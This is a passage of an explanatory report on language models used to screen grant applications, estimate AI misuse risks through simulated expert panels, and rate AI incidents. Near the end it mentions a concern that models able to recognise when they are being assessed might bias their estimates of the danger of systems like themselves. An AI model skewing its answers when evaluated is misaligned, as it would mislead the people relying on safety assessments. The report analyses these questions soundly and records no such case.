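| Language model | 715 | 175 | 54% |
| Keywords | 589 | 68 | 21% |

If a funder had relied on the language model, more than half of the applications the committee wanted would never have reached an expert. The keyword method was also more accurate overall, at 81% compared with 72% for the language model.

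This is strong evidence against that particular system, but weaker evidence about language models in general. The paper does not name the model. The system's designers also added rules that automatically excluded applications containing certain phrases, which may have caused some of the 175 losses. Specialists had written the keyword list for this programme, whereas the model had to match each application's objectives to predefined categories. A prompt with the same specialist knowledge might have done much better, as a full codebook did in Çelebi and Penczynski's tests.

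Experts can still reject a weak application that passes the screen, but they never see a good one that fails it. Nagarajappa and colleagues therefore argue that funders should judge a screening method mainly by recall, the share of good applications that it keeps. A method that keeps every application has perfect recall but saves no work, so a funder also has to decide how many good applications it is willing to lose to save a given number of reviews.

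### Triage with human checks at La Caixa

The La Caixa Foundation in Barcelona uses AI to help screen biomedical research applications, but people make the final decision. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in which an algorithm flags immature applications for a human overseer to consider removing. According to Sandström and Thelwall, two experts briefly check the applications the model scores lowest, and the foundation rejects those that both experts also consider weak. The rest go to full review by three experts.

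*When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a news report, describes one round in which a system combining three algorithms trained on past applications flagged 122 of 714 applications. Two experts reinstated 46 of them, and the foundation rejected the other 76. It then sent the remaining 638 applications to full review and funded 34.

The experts overruled the system on 46 of the 122 applications it flagged (38%), so the human check mattered. It also took up much of the time the system saved. The experts did 244 short reviews, two for each flagged application, and the foundation avoided 228 full reviews, three for each of the remaining 76. The scheme is worthwhile only if a short review takes much less time than a full one, which it presumably does.

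The foundation aims to remove applications that have no chance of success, but these figures cannot show whether the 76 had any chance, because they never had a full review. If they had been as good as the rest, about 4 of them would have won funding (76 × 34 ÷ 638). The true number is probably lower, since two experts had agreed that they were weak. But the experts knew that the system had flagged these applications, and this could have influenced them, as the ticked themes may have influenced reviewers of consultation responses. The foundation could find out by sending all the flagged applications to full review for one year, without telling the reviewers which they were. This would take a few hundred reviews.

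### AI-only rejection in the UK

CRANE, a British research network that funds cyber security research with UKRI's support, went further than La Caixa by using AI to reject half of the applications to a 2026 call before any person had looked at them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash from academics, the network agreed to review all the applications again, the magazine reported in *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

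In its call for proposals, CRANE (2026) warned applicants that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment". It also said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that a panel would make the final ranking decisions. But an applicant could easily take this to mean that a person would at least read every application. When a panel ranks only the half of applications that passed the AI screening, the largest single decision has been left to the tool.

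The call suited a cheap first check in some ways. CRANE had about £580,000 to distribute in grants of up to £50,000, and had planned to announce the results six weeks after the deadline. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI decisions might be acceptable for small grants, where expert time costs too much relative to the award.

The share of applications rejected is harder to defend. If CRANE's tool was about as accurate as Gemma in the UKRI test, rejecting half would have removed about a third of the applications that reviewers placed in the top fifth. The tool may have been more or less accurate than that. The second review could show which if the new reviewers do not know which applications the tool rejected and CRANE publishes the comparison.

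### What funders' rules restrict

Most early rules addressed reviewers using chatbots on their own initiative. In July 2023 the Australian Research Council banned generative AI from peer review after learning of reviews apparently written by ChatGPT, according to STM Publishing News' *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review*. The US National Institutes of Health had introduced a similar ban that summer. In March 2026, Thorne and colleagues described a double standard in the UK, where applicants could use generative AI to plan and edit their applications but reviewers could not use it.

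One reason for such bans is confidentiality, since a reviewer who pastes an application into a public chatbot gives the applicant's unpublished ideas to a company. A funder that runs an open model on its own secure computers, as UKRI did for the scoring test, avoids this problem but still has to show that the scores are accurate enough for the decision.

UKRI is moving towards limited use of AI in grant assessment. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) reviews eight changes to assessment that UKRI announced in September 2026. They include AI-assisted assessment and, separately, triage by staff, which UKRI describes as a test. UKRI also promised to maintain "the centrality of human judgement to funding decisions". CRANE's example shows that this promise could still allow a first cut made without human judgement, as long as human judgement was central to the final ranking.

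### The case for triage and the case against

Supporters of triage point first to the growing number of applications. *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), reports growth ranging from 14% for British Academy postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The researchers think AI has played a significant part, because the sharp increases began soon after ChatGPT's launch, but they accept that there could be other explanations. Reviewers also turn down about nine in ten of UKRI's review requests, according to a personal communication cited by Sandström and Thelwall. Long delays harm applicants too, including those who eventually get funded.

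The existing system also sets a low standard. Reviewers' scores correlate at only 0.24, and some funders already choose at random among applications that pass a quality threshold. A model with a correlation of 0.26 would do better than chance at that stage, and no applicant would lose a review. The most convincing uses for the scores are replacing this random selection, breaking ties, and flagging applications for another look when the model and the reviewers disagree sharply.

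The argument is weaker when the model replaces the only human reading. An applicant who gets harsh reviewers this year may do better next time, but if several funders adopt the same model, it can mark down the same applicant in every competition. Models trained on past successes may also favour familiar kinds of project. Thelwall and colleagues worry that models will be slower than experts to recognise the importance of a new problem, such as an emerging virus, and that applicants will start tailoring their applications to the model. If they do, a correlation measured on applications from 2023 could fall once the funder announces the system.

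They also point out that triage shifts responsibility from reviewers to funders. UK funders design the process but largely leave the outcome to academic reviewers and panels. A funder that rejects applications based on a model's score has made that decision itself and is responsible for it, much as McMahon held the US government responsible for its use of ChatGPT.

On present evidence, a funder could reasonably use a model to choose which applications get a quick human reading first, as long as a person can reinstate any of them. The funder should flag a small share of applications, chosen by rank rather than by a fixed score, and send a random sample of the rejected ones to full review each year. If none of 100 sampled applications were fundable, the true share of fundable applications among those rejected would probably be below about 3%. A funder that supports only 5% of its applications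 might still find 3% too high, and would need a larger sample before it stopped checking.

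## Estimating AI risks and rating AI incidents

People who set safety rules for AI want estimates of how much damage criminals will do with future AI systems, and some researchers now get these estimates from language models. Nobody can check these estimates the way a funder can check a model's rejections, by sending some of them to full review.

### Why risk models need guesses

A risk model breaks a possible harm into parts that are easier to estimate. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply how often people attempt an attack by the chance that it succeeds and by the damage it does. They take starting values from past data, then estimate how each value would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability.

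Experience helps little with the second step, especially for rare disasters. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several hypothetical abilities. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence about which rate is right. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that experts often resort to best guesses, and recommends ways of handling uncertainty besides asking for a probability.

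The Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, makes such guesses more systematic. Experts separately write down an estimate and their reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their figures, sometimes over several rounds.

Asking experts to estimate AI risks takes months and needs people who are hard to find. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For a single type of attack, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability. They had to give a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates, then go through them again after a discussion.

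A simulated panel replaces these people with a language model that answers the same question several times, each time with a prompt describing a different expert.

### Testing a simulated panel on known results

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) automated the whole procedure. Their cybersecurity panel has five personas: a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each gives an estimate, a plausible range and reasons. The model also plays the mediator and summarises the answers without names, and each persona then revises its estimate.

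They first had the panels estimate known figures, the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They hid one result, showed the panel the others with a description of each agent, and asked it to estimate the missing figure. These are the correlations between the estimates and the true results.

| Model | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
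| GPT-5.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| GLM-5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The first two are frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the other three are open models. The frontier models' average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average score. Llama, the only model without extended reasoning, had an error of 10.8 points on Cybench. Memory probably doesn't explain the good results, because the frontier models' errors were about three to four times as large when Lorenz and Fritz asked them to recall Cybench scores without any other information.

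The test is easier than the correlations suggest, though. BountyBench has three types of task with very different success rates, and simply guessing each type's average gives a correlation of 0.79. Within each type, the panels' correlation averaged about 0.71. Predicting a missing score in a table of AI results is also different from predicting how many criminals will use an AI system. The panels answered in a single round, so these results cannot show whether revising the estimates improves them.

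### Where the models' estimates parted

Lorenz and Fritz then gave the two frontier models questions that human experts had answered in earlier studies. In one of these studies, two groups of experts had estimated the chance that attackers using AI systems of increasing ability would succeed at one step of an attack. GPT-5.1 differed from the first group by 5.0 points on average. Opus 4.1 differed by 12.8 points and gave systematically higher estimates. Both models were closer to the first group than the second group was, since the two human groups differed by 16.6 points.

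The other cybersecurity test used the ransomware questions that Murray and colleagues had asked their nine experts. Fritz also co-wrote that study. The models' estimates were close to the experts' for probabilities but not for counts. The table gives the median estimates for the most capable AI system, and its last row multiplies the two medians to give a rough total.

| | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Human experts | Opus 4.1 |
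|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 27 | 30 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 200 | 310 | 400 | 900 |
| Total attempts each year | 2,000 | 8,370 | 12,000 | 157,500 |

Opus's total is 19 times GPT-5.1's, although both models mentioned the same obstacles to growth, such as law enforcement. Two estimates of a count can be further apart than two estimates of a probability, because a probability cannot exceed 100% and a count has no upper limit.

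The model also mattered more than the persona. In the first round, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per question, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Revision therefore made each panel look much more certain but brought the models only slightly closer together.

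One large gap came from an ambiguous question. According to the information sheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000, but four of the five personas on each model started from about $165,000 (0.30 × $550,000), which is arguably what the question asked for. If the risk model also multiplies by the payment rate, using the lower figure counts the 30% twice. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified that they wanted the amount that paying victims give, every first-round estimate for the weakest AI system was within 6% of $550,000.

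In the original run, one Opus persona interpreted the question as intended and answered $575,000. After reading in the summary that one expert's answer was notably higher than the rest, it lowered its answer to $275,000. Revision can therefore remove a correct minority answer as well as a mistake.

Models can also agree with each other but differ from experts. Lorenz and Fritz used two language models to repeat a well-known study of experts' estimates of how far melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both models gave about 65 millimetres, roughly half the experts' 120. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

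### Nine models of cyber risk

Murray and colleagues used simulated experts on a much larger scale. They built risk models for nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to state espionage. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one type, ransomware against small companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated it for the other eight, using five personas, and one human expert looked through the estimates for implausible values.

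Human experts and experts simulated by Sonnet both gave estimates for the ransomware model. Sonnet's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than theirs, by up to 70%. The human experts expected AI to increase total risk much more than Sonnet did, in places more than ten times as much. Murray and colleagues therefore warn that the simulated experts may systematically underestimate risk.

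This looks less like a general tendency of language models when compared with Lorenz and Fritz's results. Measured against the same nine experts, Sonnet 4.5's estimates of quantities were too low, GPT-5.1's estimates were a little low, and Opus 4.1's were far too high. The prompts also differed, so the choice of model may not explain all of the differences. But a researcher who had used only one of the three models could easily have mistaken its bias for a property of simulated experts.

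Sonnet's estimates also varied less between personas than the human estimates did between people. Its risk estimates did not always rise with the difficulty of the tasks the imagined AI system could perform. They should have, because the prompt stated that the system could also do every easier task. Murray and colleagues suggest that their ranking of the tasks by difficulty may be wrong, or that the model gave too much weight to how relevant each task was. The human experts saw all the tasks at once, which probably helped them stay consistent. In Lorenz and Fritz's tests, each persona could see its earlier answers, and the estimates mostly rose as expected.

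In two of the nine risk models, AI at its late-2025 level appeared to reduce the total risk. Part of the reason was that Sonnet expected AI tools to get in skilled attackers' way. But another part was statistical. For quantities, the researchers turn a range and a best guess into a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose that without AI the best guess for the number of attackers is 10, with a range from 5 to 60. The average is 17.5. If the model then raises the best guess to 11 but gives a range of only 8 to 20, the average falls to 12. The estimated risk drops even though the best guess rose, because the new range leaves out the unlikely but very high values. Murray and colleagues found that Sonnet often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the starting values had.

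They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point that other experts can criticise.

### How small differences multiply

A risk model multiplies its factors, so small differences between estimates can compound. Suppose model B's estimate is 15% higher than model A's for each of five factors. Model B's overall risk estimate would then be about twice model A's.

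| Factor | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 23 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 50 | 57.5 |
| Chance of getting in | 10% | 11.5% |
| Chance of finishing the attack | 40% | 46% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $575,000 |
| **Expected damage each year** | **$20.0 million** | **$40.2 million** |

The total doubles because the five factors are multiplied together and each is 15% higher for model B (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01). A regulator with a limit of $30 million would approve the AI system on model A's figures and block it on model B's, although the two models' figures are close on every row.

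This is the worst case, in which all the differences go in the same direction. If each factor were equally likely to be 15% too high or too low by the same ratio, the errors would partly cancel and the total would typically be off by a factor of about 1.4. But a model that rates AI as helpful to attackers at one step will probably rate it as helpful at the others too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that most current risk models treat their factors as independent, which is rarely justified.

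If one language model estimated the risk both with and without AI, a constant bias would cancel out of the comparison. But in Murray and colleagues' work, the starting values come from past data and human review, so any tendency of the model to answer high or low looks like an effect of AI.

One alternative is to ask experts to estimate the total directly. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that cybersecurity experts would do this better than they would answer many narrow questions. This would avoid multiplying errors but hide where the experts disagree. In the ransomware study, the separate factors showed that the disagreement was mostly about counts.

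### How the MIT AI Incident Tracker rates harm

Other researchers use language models to rate harm that has already happened. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI reportedly caused harm, and sorts them by cause, type of risk and severity. The 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have used its results.

Mylius (2025) described the first version of the tool in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. In one request, the model summarised and classified the incident. In a second, it rated the severity of each of ten kinds of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss, using only the facts extracted in the first step, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. Spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a person's. The tool used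 "the latest version of Claude Sonnet", so a new release from Anthropic could change the tool.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of the ratings, in which two reviewers and eight models classified the same ten incidents. The reviewers worked separately at first, then agreed on a final answer for each incident. On severity, the reviewers' first answers had a weighted kappa of only 0.31 (weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones). Several models agreed more closely with the final severity ratings than the reviewers had first agreed with each other.

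Low agreement between people makes this an easy standard to meet, as with the vague consultation themes. The comparison also favours the models because it scores them against an answer the reviewers reached after discussion, while the 0.31 comes from the reviewers' separate first answers.

The models did worst when assigning incidents to the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. Four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations and suggest five clarifications to the prompt. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' agreement on every classification.

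Clarifying the definitions was sensible, but the team developed and tested the new prompt on the same ten incidents, so some of the improvement may not carry over to others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative recognises this and plans to hold back a separate set of human-reviewed incidents. Ten incidents is also a very small sample. If a model is right on 80% of incidents, the margin of error is about ±25 percentage points with ten incidents and about ±6 with 200.

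Classifications also vary between runs of the same model. Over three runs, Opus 4.6 gave the same classification 94% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. In November 2026, when its *AI Incident Tracker* covered 1,600 incidents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative still described the tracker's trends as indicative because nobody had completed a systematic validation study.

### When a new model looks like a trend

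Suppose the tracker receives 100 similar incidents every year, and the old model rates 15 of them as severe while a new one rates 25. If the team switches models halfway through the second year and leaves the old ratings in place, the chart will look like this:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model throughout | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| New model throughout | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Published figures | 15 | 20 | 25 |

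Severe harm appears to rise steadily by two-thirds, although only the model has changed. The MIT team plans to avoid this by reclassifying the whole database with the new model and prompts. Ratings from different years will then be comparable with each other, but not with figures that journalists or officials copied from the old version. Publishing both models' ratings for a sample of incidents would help readers see how much of any change comes from the switch.

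The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, also uses language models to classify the events its monitor finds in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, GPT-4o mini filters out unrelated events and GPT-4o classifies the rest as incidents, in which AI caused harm, or hazards, in which it plausibly could. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, then uses three articles about each event to record details including the type and severity of harm. The page gives no figures for how well any of these models agree with people.

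Here a change of model could affect the number of incidents as well as their severity. The OECD reports that the monitor analyses about 1,000 events a day and keeps around 10. If a new model wrongly accepted just 1% of the other 990, the count would double, unless a later check of the individual articles caught the mistakes. (Elsewhere on the page, the average is 30 a day, in which case the count would rise by about a third.)

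In November 2024, the monitor switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models, and the OECD has been re-annotating the earlier records with language models. Until that work is complete, comparisons between records from before and after the switch will partly reflect the change in method.

### The case for simulated experts and the case against

Supporters argue that simulated panels are cheap, repeatable and open to inspection. The first two points are hard to dispute. Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware panel took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Opus 4.1. When they added newer measurements to the ice-sheet study, GPT-5.1's estimates fell by 11% to 28%. Human experts would have had to meet again to revise their estimates, and might have stuck to their first answers.

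Reading a model's explanation may not show how it reached its estimate. Lorenz and Fritz found the ransom problem by reading how the models had worked, but the $165,000 appeared only in Opus's longer record of reasoning, not in its written explanations. Two panels can also give the same reasons for very different numbers. Across all the ransomware questions, the kinds of argument in the explanations accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the estimates, beyond what the panel and the question already explained.

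The main objection is that a narrow spread may reflect one model's habits instead of knowledge. Five personas share the same training and differ by a paragraph of text, so their agreement is closer to repeated runs of one model than to the independent opinions of five human experts, who have had different careers and seen different attacks. Lorenz and Fritz's results support this objection, because the plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time even on the benchmark questions, where the estimates were accurate.

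They recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the gap between different models. This is much better than relying on the final spread, but it cannot reveal errors that the models share. The ice-sheet estimates for 2050 may contain such errors.

Jackson and colleagues also worry that AI systems would be helping to estimate the danger of systems like themselves. As models get better at recognising when people are assessing them, they might bias their answers. The studies here contain no evidence that this has happened, and the large gap between Opus and GPT-5.1 does not suggest a common bias in either direction. The concern would be more serious if a company used its own model to estimate whether that model was safe to release.

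### What official frameworks require

No official framework appears to rely on simulated experts today. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for AI companies asks for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires companies to assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but largely leaves the method open. Neither the code nor the law requires or forbids simulated experts, so a company could include their estimates in its assessment.

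Model-based incident ratings are closer to official use than model-based risk estimates, since the OECD publishes the ratings to inform AI policy. The ratings are also easier to check, because a person can read the incident reports.

The most useful test of risk estimates would be to compare them with quantities that researchers can measure later. Some parts of a risk model can be tested by experiment. Researchers can give some volunteers access to an AI system, withhold it from others, and compare how many in each group complete a harmless version of a task. Jackson and colleagues suggest using such trials to check individual parts of the model. Before each trial, human experts and simulated panels run on several models could record their predictions, all using the same information.

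Counts are harder to check because attackers do not report their attacks and victims often keep quiet. Researchers could instead ask the models to predict next year's number of publicly reported attacks, using a named source with a fixed definition. Comparing the predictions with the reported number would not measure the effect of AI, but it would show whether Opus's high estimates or Sonnet's low ones are closer to reality on a similar question.

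Jackson and colleagues give comparing models a higher research priority than comparing prompts, which fits Lorenz and Fritz's tests, where results differed more between models than between prompts. If simulated panels predicted the trials as well as human experts did, they could supply the probabilities in a risk model. Counts should still come from records and people unless the panels also estimated them well, and the range given for each count should be wide enough to include the different models' estimates.
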